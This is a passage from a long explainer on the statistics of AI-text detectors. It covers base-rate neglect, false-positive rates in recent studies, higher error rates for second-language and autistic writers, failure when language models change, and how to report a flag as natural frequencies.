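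Evidence that doesn't depend on style is more useful. Vanderbilt University suggests talking to the student and checking whether the paper's sources exist, since chatbots sometimes invent them. It also suggests comparing the paper with the student's earlier work, though that comparison partly depends on style.

A 2026 dispute at Brown University, over exam scores rather than detector flags, shows that strong evidence about a class can fall far short of proof about a student. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) describes how the economist Roberto Serrano gave 86 students a take-home midterm, on which they averaged 96 out of 100. He then announced that students would take the final under supervision, and that the midterm would count only if the two sets of grades roughly matched. Twenty-seven students dropped the course or skipped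 the final, and the other 59 averaged 49 on it.

Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI on the midterm, a base rate of at least 58%. Topaz and Bahl found almost no relationship between the 59 students' midterm and final scores, as one would expect if many of the midterm answers were not the students' own work. But a final that tested very different material could have produced the same result. Topaz and Bahl conclude that no one can tell from the scores which students used AI, if any did, and that the scores alone don't justify punishing anyone.

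Serrano cancelled the midterm for the whole class and made the final worth 80% of the grade. This meant he didn't have to decide who had cheated, but any student who had honestly earned a high midterm score lost it too.

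## Detectors with few false alarms and the spread of AI text

The tallies for OpenAI's 2023 detector used a false-positive rate of 9% and base rates between 5% and 30%. The best commercial detectors now wrongly flag fewer than one human-written text in a hundred, and in some settings as many as half of the texts they check may be AI-written. Both changes make a flag more likely to be right, so neglecting the base rate does less harm than it did. But when AI text is common, assuming that every unflagged text is human-written is riskier.

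### Current error rates

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one based on the language model RoBERTa. They collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020 and had four language models each write a counterpart to every passage. The table shows how many of the human passages each detector wrongly flagged.

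| Genre | Average length | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 967 words | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 53% |
| Résumés | 790 words | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 69% |
| News | 460 words | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 78% |
| Blogs | 199 words | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 65% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 words | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 52% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 words | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 31% |

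The commercial detectors did worst on short texts. They missed at most 7% of the AI passages in any genre. These results somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas used the test passages to choose the best cut-off for each detector and genre. With a single cut-off of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, one of the models tested.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution decide the highest false-positive rate it will accept, which they call a policy cap, and then adjust the detector's cut-off to stay below it. Under a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed less than 0.4% of each model's passages, and Originality.ai missed between 1% and 23%. GPTZero missed all of them, because it wrongly flagged 0.7% of the human passages at every cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9 and could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. Under a cap of 1%, GPTZero missed no more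 than 3%.

A policy cap on the false-positive rate limits the share of human texts that are flagged, but not the share of flags that are wrong. If a detector catches nearly every AI-written essay and wrongly flags 0.5% of the human ones, then 10,000 essays with a base rate of 1% produce about 100 correct flags and 50 wrong ones. At that base rate, an institution that wants no more than one wrong flag in a hundred would need a cap of about 0.01%.

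The research organisation Epoch AI ran a harder test using detector versions from June 2026. It took 495 passages of about 500 words from 99 well-known authors, all written before ChatGPT. Three recent models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote one set of passages from a short prompt and another imitating a particular author, after reading five of that author's passages.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
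|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| AI passages missed, short prompt | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| AI passages missed, imitated style | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |
| Scientific passages missed, imitated style | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

Imitating an author therefore raised the miss rate from less than 1% to between 10% and 18%, and to more than 24% in scientific writing. Epoch AI counted "Mixed" verdicts as misses because the models had written these passages in full. If "Mixed" counts as a detection, Pangram's overall miss rate for imitations falls from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%.

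Newer versions of Pangram rarely flag human text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that version 4.1 had no false positives and detected 96.7% of documents written entirely by AI.

Other detectors raise far more false alarms. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared several on the same academic texts from 2018 to 2022, and their false-positive rates ranged from less than 1% to nearly 100%. A detector with a low average rate can also have a much higher rate for some groups of writers.

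### An archive from before ChatGPT

Published error rates come from other people's texts, but an institution that has kept work from before ChatGPT can measure the false-positive rate on its own population, because nearly every flag on that work is a false alarm.

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel did this with 7,462 applications submitted to an American master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. Each application included at least five essays. The 2022 deadline was one day after ChatGPT's release, so few applicants that year, if any, could have used it. The table gives the number of applicants per 1,000 with at least one flagged essay in 2022 and 2025.

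| What counts as a flag | 2022 | 2025 | Most that can be wrong in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 14 | 561 | 2.5% of flags |
| Pangram "AI" | 5 | 459 | 1.1% of flags |
| Pangram "AI" or "Mixed" | 119 | 630 | 19% of flags |

The last column follows from the other two. Even if all 1,000 applicants in 2025 had written their own essays, GPTZero would have wrongly flagged only about 14 of them at the 2022 rate. At most 14 of the 561 flags can therefore be wrong, or 2.5%. In general,

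$$\frac{P(H)\,P(+ \mid H)}{P(+)} \le \frac{P(+ \mid H)}{P(+)}$$

The left side is the false discovery proportion. The right side is the false-positive rate divided by the share of all items flagged. An institution can measure both that rate and that share without knowing the base rate or the sensitivity.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether one counts essays or applicants. GPTZero flagged only 0.3% of the essays from 2022, but each applicant had at least five chances of a false alarm, and 1.4% of applicants had at least one.

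Visokay and colleagues show that an error rate measured on one set of texts can be misleading when applied to another. They adjusted an open version of Pangram so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the human texts in a standard English test collection. It then flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language.

An archive can't show how many AI-written essays a detector misses, and the false-positive rate may have changed if people write differently now than in 2022. The archived texts must also be in the same form as the new ones. When Isley and colleagues removed headers and essay questions from their files, the detector's label changed for 1,015 essays, mostly from AI to something else.

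### How common AI text is now

The programme forbade AI use, but in 2025 GPTZero flagged 56% of these applicants and 29% of their essays. These figures count essays that AI mainly wrote, including human drafts that it rewrote. Also counting "Mixed" labels and less confident results raises the share of flagged essays to 54%. The base rate for an essay in this pool could therefore be below a third or above a half, depending on the definition.

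After correcting for the detectors' errors, Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of web pages with at least 500 characters of text contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 30% on .com sites and 6% on .edu sites. Pew Research Center found signs that AI had written or substantially edited one in ten pages in a July 2026 sample. The share was more than a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). Someone checking a new page should therefore start from a much higher base rate than someone checking a page of unknown age.

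Error rates also depend on what counts as AI text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged none of the original scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but 64% of abstracts that AI had lightly edited. If a course allows such editing and 200 of its 1,000 students use it, a detector with that rate would wrongly flag 128 of them.

Even when false alarms are very rare, the share of flags that are wrong depends on how common AI text is. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS reports that 273 of the 969 papers submitted to its 2026 track for position papers had a Pangram score of 100%, meaning that every section contained some text that looked AI-generated. Audits had put the false-positive rate below 0.1%, so only about one of the 273 flags should be wrong. Pangram flagged only 1% of the papers that another machine-learning conference, ICLR, accepted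 in 2026. With the same false-positive rate, up to a tenth of those flags could be wrong.

### Where neglect still changes the verdict

The following table shows the positive predictive value of a detector with a sensitivity of 95%.

| False-positive rate | Base rate of 1% | Base rate of 10% | Base rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 68% | 95% |
| 1% | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

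A reader who neglects the base rate always gives the answer in the last column. That answer is wrong by 79 percentage points when the false-positive rate is 5% and the base rate is 1%, but by less than one point when the false-positive rate is 0.1% and the base rate is 10%.

Whether base-rate neglect changes a decision depends on how sure the instructor needs to be. If "more likely than not" is enough, neglect changes the decision in only two of the nine cases, those at 16% and 49%. If the instructor requires 80%, it also changes the decision in the case at 68%. If the instructor requires 95%, it changes the decision in five cases, including both at 91%.

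Even a small error can matter to a university deciding whether to check everyone's essays. If 1% of the essays are AI-written and the detector's false-positive rate is 0.1%, checking 10,000 essays produces 95 right flags and about 10 wrong ones, so nearly one flag in ten is wrong. A reader who neglects the base rate expects only one flag in a thousand to be wrong.

At low base rates, the share of flags that are right also depends on differences in the false-positive rate that are too small for ordinary tests to measure. Epoch AI found no false alarms for Pangram or GPTZero among 495 human passages, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate and a sensitivity of 95%, only 61% of flags would be right if the base rate were 1%, compared with 99% if it were 50%.

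### When an unflagged text is AI-written

When the base rate of AI text is higher, flags are more reliable, but a larger share of unflagged texts is also AI-written. The next table gives this share, assuming a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| AI-written texts missed | Base rate of 1% | Base rate of 10% | Base rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 25% | 0.3% | 3% | 20% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 8% | 44% |

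Epoch AI found a miss rate of roughly 25% for imitations of scientific writing. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) found in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* that Pangram missed 80% of the scientific abstracts that one recent model had rewritten. If half of all abstracts came from that model, 44% of the unflagged abstracts would be AI-written, so a clean result would be almost no evidence of human authorship.

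The admissions essays are a less extreme example. GPTZero flagged 294 of every 1,000 essays in 2025. If almost all of those flags were right but the detector missed a quarter of the AI-written essays, about 392 essays were AI-written. The 98 it missed would be among the 706 unflagged essays, or about one in seven. The miss rate of a quarter is an assumption, because Isley and colleagues could not measure it, but they too expect their figures to understate the use of AI.

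Reading "0% AI" as a 0% chance that AI wrote the text is the same kind of mistake as reading "98% AI" as a 98% chance. Students are less likely to complain about the first mistake, but it can still be unfair, for example to honest applicants competing with people whose AI-written essays went undetected.

### When a second detector helps

Suppose two detectors each catch 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flag 1% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-written, each detector flags 95 of the 100 AI-written essays and 99 of the 9,900 human ones. If their errors are independent, both flag about 90 AI-written essays but only about one human essay. If they make exactly the same mistakes, both flag the same 99 human essays, and the second flag provides no new information.

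Visokay and colleagues tested whether two detectors make errors independently. They ran the open version of Pangram, which learned from labelled examples, and Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to language models, on 1.77 million English-language pages from before 2022. Pangram wrongly flagged about 10% of these human-written pages and Binoculars about 3%. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages (0.3% of the total), close to the 5,422 expected if their false alarms were independent.

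This is good evidence that different kinds of detectors can make different mistakes, but a detector that flagged pages at random would also have false alarms independent of another detector's. In the study's statistical model, Binoculars was close to random on web pages, flagging AI-written ones about as often as human-written ones. But it caught 73% of AI texts in a standard test collection, so a second flag from it may be useful for only some kinds of text.

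The two detectors tended to miss the same texts. Each missed a little over a quarter of the AI-written texts in that collection. If their errors had been independent, about 8% of the texts would have been missed by both, but the actual figure was about 13%. A second clean result is therefore less reassuring than it seems. Pangram 4's misses overlapped even more with those of the open version, so Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of their estimate to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

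Requiring detectors to agree can also make them nearly useless. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) tested image detectors on 400 pictures, half of them AI-generated. Requiring two detectors to agree cut the false-positive rate from 28% to 2%. But when the two least similar detectors had to agree, they caught only 15 of the 200 AI images.

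An instructor who tries one detector after another until one flags an essay raises the chance of a false alarm. Nakajima and Mizuno trained 23 detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If the detectors' errors had been independent, it would have flagged about 21%, so some detectors wrongly flagged the same abstracts.

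### New language models and old counts

Nakajima and Mizuno built those 23 detectors to study what happens when language models change. They took 4,000 abstracts published in a scientific journal between 2009 and 2018 and used 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, to rewrite them. They then trained detectors on text from a company's earlier models and tested them on text from its next one, keeping the false-positive rate at 1%.

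For 18 of the 20 versions that had a predecessor, sensitivity stayed above 85%. It fell to 26.6% for GPT-5 and to 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, although detectors had caught more than 99% of the rewrites by Meta's previous version. These two models' vocabulary differed most from that of their nearest predecessors. A detector can work well for several releases and then fail on the next, so its age is a poor guide to whether its error rates still hold.

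Such a drop in sensitivity also makes flags less reliable. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 abstracts are AI-rewritten. With a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector produces 990 correct flags and 90 wrong ones, so 92% of its flags are correct. If everyone who uses AI switches to a model whose text the detector catches only 3.8% of the time, the detector produces 38 correct flags and the same 90 wrong ones. Only 30% of its flags are now correct, even though the base rate and the false-positive rate haven't changed.

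A very low false-alarm rate protects against this. Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram 3.3.2, which wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. If the 1,000 rewrites in the example all came from Muse-Glimmer, Pangram would miss 798 of them and flag the other 202, along with about two human abstracts, so 99% of its flags would still be right.

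Adding the new model's texts to the training data helps, but not always enough. A single detector trained on rewrites by all 23 versions still missed about a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest models caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites, so updating a detector can make it worse at catching text from older models that some people still use.

An institution with an archive can measure the false-positive rate again whenever its detector changes. To measure sensitivity, it needs new texts from the models its students are using, and it has to repeat the test when students switch models. Published figures can be outdated by the time they appear. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on September 30, 2026, and Nakajima and Mizuno's study of it appeared in October.

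## Writers for whom the average error rate is wrong

Even an up-to-date false-positive rate may not apply to the student whose essay the detector has flagged. A rate of 1 in 100 means that the detector flagged 1 in 100 of the human-written essays it was tested on. If it flags 1 in 10 essays by some of those writers and hardly any by the rest, the average is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

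Base rates have the same weakness, because they also come from a reference class. The reference-class problem is that every writer belongs to many groups, each group may have its own rates, and Bayes' theorem doesn't determine which group an instructor should use. Schnell makes a similar argument about detectors, that there is no single distribution of human writing. A mathematician proving a lemma, a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language produce very different texts.

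### One tally for two groups

Suppose 1,000 writers each submit an essay, 10% of them use AI, and a detector catches 95% of the AI-written essays. Its false-positive rate is 10% for 100 of the writers and 0.5% for the other 900. The counts in the table are averages, so some are fractions.

| | Group of 100 | Other 900 | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged | 9.5 of 10 | 85.5 of 90 | 95 of 100 |
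| Human-written essays flagged | 9 of 90 | 4 of 810 | 13 of 900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 51% | 95% | 88% |

A university that pooled all its writers would correctly report that 95 of every 108 flagged writers used AI, which is a proper natural frequency. But a flagged student in the smaller group has only about an even chance of having used AI, because that group has a tenth of the writers and gets 9 of the 13 wrong flags.

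The pooled count could mislead an instructor more than "98% AI" does, because it is more convincing. An instructor who sees a bare percentage may at least ask what it measures. "95 of every 108" includes the base rate and shows the wrong flags, so it can seem complete, but it combines two very different groups without showing that it does. The old physician's tally had the same limit, since her 8 sick patients out of 103 with the symptom were a good guide only to new patients who resembled them. The idea that people trust a pooled count more than a vague score is a conjecture that nobody seems to have tested.

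### Second-language writers in 2023

The best-known evidence that error rates can differ this much concerns people writing in a second language. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91.

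Liang and colleagues traced much of the difference to perplexity, which measures how much a text surprises a language model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

N is the number of words, and P is the probability the model assigned to each word based on the words before it. If the model assigned every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. AI text tends to have low perplexity, but so does the writing of people with a limited vocabulary.

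To test this explanation, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average false-positive rate fell from 61.3% to 11.6%. Schnell observes that AI assistance had made the essays look more human. The researchers also had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, and the share that the detectors flagged rose from 5% to 57%. Because ChatGPT had reworded both sets, a flag on either was no longer simply a mistake. But the rewording lowered the rate in one set and raised it in the other, which suggests that the detectors were reacting to the vocabulary.

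Liang and colleagues call their work a pilot study. The TOEFL essays came from a single Chinese educational forum, and their writers differed from American eighth-graders in more than their first language. Most of the detectors also relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so the 61.3% figure applies to early detectors.

### One exam and many kinds of writing

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues found no such disadvantage in detectors they built for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. The team had a large collection of GRE essays to work with. Jiang, a researcher at ETS, which runs the exam, puts the detectors' accuracy at close to 100%.

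*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026), by one of the study's co-authors, explains why a single exam is an easier case. The essay questions and time limit are fixed, candidates write under supervision, and the examiners have many human answers for comparison. Hao warns against overreacting to Liang's small dataset but accepts that error rates may differ for second-language writers and people with an unusual style.

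So the two studies are compatible. A developer can make a detector fair to second-language writers in one exam, but an instructor who runs a term paper through a general-purpose detector can't assume it will be equally fair.

### Newer detectors on second-language writing

In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) ran Liang's essays through Plagramme, a newer commercial detector. It flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23%) and none of the American ones. The best detector in 2023 had flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays, but the improvement may be smaller than it seems, because the essays have been online since 2023 and developers may have trained on them. If 10% of essays are AI-written and a detector catches 95% of those, a false-positive rate of 23% means only 31% of flagged essays are AI-written.

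Perplexity no longer explains the gap, since it was almost unrelated to Plagramme's scores. In Czech there was no clear gap. Plagramme flagged 2 of 100 essays by second-language writers and 1 of 100 by young native speakers. The second-language essays even had higher perplexity, which Al Ali and colleagues attribute to grammatical mistakes, because a language model gives them a low probability.

GPTZero and Pangram may be less biased against second-language writers of English. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found no evidence that false-positive rates differed for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. But false positives were so rare that one group could have had twice the other's rate without the researchers noticing. If applications were spread evenly over the six years, about 3,700 came from before ChatGPT, and at GPTZero's average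 false-positive rate of 0.8%, about 30 of those would have been wrongly flagged.

*Style as a Confound* controls for differences between writers by comparing each text with an edited version of itself. It uses 135,389 documents by non-native speakers, mostly academic papers and application essays, which native speakers at an editing company corrected. The table shows the false-positive rates of four of the 13 detectors on documents from before ChatGPT.

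| Detector | Original text | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Editing by native speakers reduced false alarms for MAGE but increased them for Fast-DetectGPT, which suggests that second-language English was not their main cause. The choice of detector affected the false-alarm rate far more than the editing did. However, the study included no commercial detectors and used the same cut-off of 0.5 for all 13 detectors, which may be a poor choice for some of them.

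Older figures still circulate. A 2026 review of research on medical students, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, gives median false-positive rates of 55.7% for non-native speakers and 3.2% for native speakers across six experiments. It concludes that a non-native student is about 17 times as likely to be falsely accused, but this is the ratio of false flags, and not every flag leads to an accusation. A university that applied the 55.7% rate to GPTZero or Pangram would probably be as wrong about its second-language students as one that applied the overall average to a detector like those of 2023.

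In the 2023 results, asking ChatGPT to polish an essay reduced the risk of a flag, but newer studies find the opposite, so advice based on those results could also backfire. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* reports that polishing human-written abstracts with ChatGPT or Gemini raised their scores on all three detectors tested. GPTZero's average score was 20% for abstracts polished with ChatGPT and 56% for those polished with Gemini. If a course allows such help and second-language students use it more than others, they will get more false flags, even from a detector that flags both groups' unaided writing at the same rate.

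### Autistic writers

Some autistic people wrongly accused of using AI suspect that their writing style was the reason. One student described her own writing as "formulaic". Chambers and Kelley tested this suspicion in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* with about 60,000 Reddit posts, one per author. Some came from 13 communities for autistic people and the rest from 12 general communities with similar first-person posts. They ran the posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognize text by GPT-2.

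The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autistic communities and 1.5% of those from the general communities. Posts in the general communities were longer, and the detector flagged long posts less often, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test with 33,216 posts cut to exactly 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%. After they adjusted for features such as sentence length and perplexity, the odds of a flag were 25% higher for the autistic communities in the first test and 50% higher in the second.

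Both false-positive rates are low, so the difference between them is less alarming than "50% higher" sounds. If 10% of texts are AI-written and a detector catches 95% of those, 86% of its flags are correct at a false-positive rate of 1.7%, and 90% are correct at 1.2%. Perplexity doesn't explain the difference in false-positive rates, since it was about the same in both sets of posts or slightly higher in those from the autistic communities.

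The researchers could not check who was autistic. They removed general posts by people who also posted in the autistic communities or mentioned autism, but some autistic writers surely remained. Chambers and Kelley suspect that the true difference is therefore larger, which is plausible because mislabelled writers make the two groups look more alike. But the communities discuss different topics, which could have created or exaggerated the difference. Some posts date from after ChatGPT's release, so a few flags may have been right. The result comes from one old detector, so it doesn't show how GPTZero, Pangram or Turnitin treat autistic students.

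The kind of text made a much bigger difference to this detector. The RoBERTa detector in *Style as a Confound*, from the same 2019 release, flagged 93% of that paper's human-written documents, compared with less than 2% of the Reddit posts. An autistic student's lab report might therefore have more in common with other lab reports than with autistic people's Reddit posts.

### How narrow a group to use

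A narrower group usually fits a writer better. The student with the lab report may be autistic, write in a second language and use many technical terms, and each of these could change the false-positive rate. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) finds that human answers to medical questions, which are full of specialized terms, resemble machine text on its measure, and suggests that false positives may be more common in technical writing. Finding this student's rate would take a test on technical writing by autistic second-language writers, because it can't be worked out by adding up the rates for the separate groups.

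Such a test would have very few cases. Al Ali and colleagues compared only 29 Czech essays by advanced second-language writers with 29 by native speakers aged 16 to 18. Plagramme flagged none of the second-language writers' essays and one of the native speakers' (3.4%). A difference of one essay is too small to show that the detector favours second-language writers. With no false alarms among 29 essays, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. At a true rate of 0.5%, a university would need about 2,000 human-written essays from a group to expect 10 false alarms. Few universities have that many for any group narrow enough to describe one student.

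It can also be hard to tell who belongs to a group. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, criticize a study that treated authors at American institutions as native speakers, because many of them grew up or trained elsewhere. An instructor may not know a student's first language and is even less likely to know whether the student is autistic. Asking could be intrusive, and guessing from a name or an accent would be worse.

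Base rates also differ between groups, and using them raises a question of fairness. In the 2025 admissions data, GPTZero flagged at least one essay by 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. Suppose that these are the true shares of AI users, and that Schnell's imaginary detector, with its likelihood ratio of 19, flags one applicant from each group. The chance that the applicant used AI is then 98% for the international applicant and 92% for the domestic one. If the programme acts only when it is at least 95% sure, it would act against the international applicant but not the domestic one, although the detector's evidence is the same for both. An honest international applicant who was flagged would be penalised because so many other international applicants used AI.

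Using one base rate for everybody treats the two applicants alike but doesn't protect both. With the overall share of 56%, the chance is 96% for each, so the programme would now act against the domestic applicant as well. It would also ignore a real difference between the groups.

Group-specific error rates are easier to defend than group-specific base rates. If a detector wrongly flags more essays by second-language writers, accounting for this makes each flag against them weaker evidence, which protects the honest ones. Using a higher base rate for the same group makes each flag stronger evidence. Both rates are relevant under Bayes' theorem, but a university can reasonably decide to adjust only for the error rates.

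Instructors' beliefs about groups may influence them even if no one states a base rate. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for an assignment. The share was twice as high among Black teenagers as among white and Latino teenagers. The survey doesn't show whether detectors or teachers' suspicions caused the difference. If teachers check some students' work more often, those students will get more false flags even if the detector has the same error rate for everyone.

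## Writing a detector result in natural frequencies

Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. It flags an essay in a course where 10% of essays are AI-written. The detector's makers could report this flag in at least four ways.

| Version | Message | What the reader must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Bare percentage | "95% AI" | What the number measures, both error rates, the base rate and the chance itself |
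| Separate error rates | "Flagged. This detector flags 95% of AI-written essays and 1% of human-written essays." | The base rate, and how to combine it with the other two figures |
| Full natural frequencies | "Flagged. Of 1,000 essays, 100 are AI-written, and the detector flags 95 of those. In addition, it flags 9 of the 900 human-written essays." | 95 + 9 = 104, then 95 out of 104 |
| Predictive value as a count | "Flagged. Of every 104 flagged essays, 95 are AI-written and 9 are human-written." | Whether the assumed base rate fits the course |

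The right answer is 95 out of 104, or 91%. The "95%" figure is close to that in this course, but it would be far too high in a course where AI-written essays are rare.

Separate error rates are more informative, but even people who use such figures at work struggle with them. The systematic review *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* found that health professionals could pick the right definitions of sensitivity and specificity from a list but were less able to define the terms unprompted.

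### Who should do the calculation

Brose, Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian versus diagnostic information in physician-patient communication*, compared versions much like the last two. In the study, 109 participants watched videos of a physician explaining a test result in counts. In one set, 50 of 1,000 patients have thyroid cancer, 20 of those 50 have a suspicious ultrasound, and so do 110 of the other 950. In the other set, 130 of 1,000 patients have a suspicious ultrasound, and 20 of those 130 have cancer. Participants then stated how many patients with a suspicious result have the disease. After one viewing, 10% of their answers were correct with the first kind of explanation and 72% with the second.

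The gap would probably be smaller for results shown on a detector's screen. Participants heard the numbers and had to remember them, whereas an instructor can reread a report. Participants given the second explanation also only had to repeat two numbers, which they could do without understanding them.

Pictures usually help people who have to calculate. Here, a diagram of all the counts raised the 10% to 37% but lowered the 72% to 61%. Once people have the answer, further counts may just give them more numbers to confuse it with.

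In *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?*, Navarrete, Correia and colleagues (2015) propose giving patients the predictive value for their own risk group. Their example is a prenatal test that detects 99% of cases and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A positive result is right 55% of the time for Down syndrome, which affects 1 in 800 births, but only 6% of the time for a condition that affects 1 in 16,000. For detectors, this would mean a separate figure for each kind of course. Navarrete and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal still needs testing.

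Leaving the calculation to readers may also make them distrust a good test. *Natural frequencies do not foster public understanding of medical test results* (Pighin, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which a positive prenatal test was right in 15 of 25 cases, or 60%. Only 20% of participants given natural frequencies put the chance that a positive result was right above one half, compared with 71% of those given percentages. The most common mistake with natural frequencies was to answer with the base rate, 15 out of 10,000.

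McDowell, Galesic and Gigerenzer replied in 2018 that this scoring rewards faulty reasoning, such as looking only at the sensitivity. They applied it to 21 other problems, and in 19 of them it did not support Pighin and colleagues' conclusion. Their objection has some merit, since 37% of the participants given percentages had subtracted the false-positive rate from the sensitivity. But the participants who answered with the base rate were still badly wrong. An instructor who did the same with the third message would put the chance at 10% instead of 91%.

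The main argument for showing the calculation is that the base rate varies. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, point out that physicians always have to adjust it to the individual case, so no fixed predictive value or set of counts fits every case. The likelihood ratio, which is 95 for the example detector, does not depend on the base rate.

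Few people can use odds and likelihood ratios, however. Schulz and colleagues gave 329 students the same problem in both formats, and 36.2% solved it with natural frequencies, compared with 21.6% with odds and likelihood ratios. When the problem involved two positive tests in a row, 10.6% solved it with likelihood ratios and 4.9% with natural frequencies. The students also judged the test more accurate when they saw its likelihood ratio, so a message such as "95 times as common among AI-written essays" might make a flag seem like stronger evidence than it is.

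Teaching helps too. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, gave 577 medical students one problem in natural frequencies and another in probabilities, before and after a one-hour course. Correct answers rose from 68% to 89% on the natural-frequency problem and from 36% to 64% on the probability problem. Some of the gain may be due to practice, because the students solved the same two problems both times. They took the second test immediately after the course, so the results don't show what they remembered later.

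On this evidence, the first screen should give the finished count and the base rate behind it. The separate counts could be one click away, next to a box where the instructor can enter another base rate and have the tool recalculate the count. None of these studies tested this layout.

### Bands for a graded score

Many detectors return a score, and a single cut-off treats an essay just above it the same as one at the top of the scale. A detector's makers can instead divide the scale into bands and count how many essays of known origin fall into each. Suppose the example detector flags scores of 0.90 or more. The invented counts below are for 10,000 essays with a base rate of 10%.

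| Score | AI-written essays | Human-written essays | Share that is AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 800 | 18 | 98% |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 150 | 72 | 68% |
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 30 | 270 | 10% |
| Below 0.50 | 20 | 8,640 | 0.2% |

A simple flag would combine the top two bands, which together contain 950 correct flags and 90 wrong ones. A score of 0.70 leaves the chance that an essay is AI-written at the base rate of 10%, even though it looks incriminating, because the third band contains 3% of the AI-written essays and 3% of the human ones.

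Real scores can mislead in the same way. *NOTAI.AI* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses a neural network's score as one of its inputs. The network's median score was 0.03 for human texts and 0.99 for unaltered AI texts, but 27.6% of the human texts and 94.2% of the AI texts scored at least 0.5. At a base rate of 10%, only 27% of the texts scoring at least 0.5 would be AI-written.

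A university could fill in the human column from archived essays written before ChatGPT and the AI column from newly generated essays, then scale both to the assumed base rate. Narrow bands need a lot of essays. If 2 of 1,000 archived essays scored 0.99 or more, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.7%, which would lower the 98% in the top band to about 92%.

### When nobody knows the base rate

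Botometer's makers assumed the same base rate for every account. A detector company knows little about any particular course, so it would do better to show results for two or three possible base rates. For the example detector, about 49 of every 100 flags are right if 1 in 100 essays is AI-written, 91 if 1 in 10 is, and 99 if half are.

The makers can also work backwards from the certainty that an instructor requires. Let b be the base rate, s the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and p the required predictive value. Bayes' theorem gives

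$$p = \frac{bs}{bs + (1-b)f}$$

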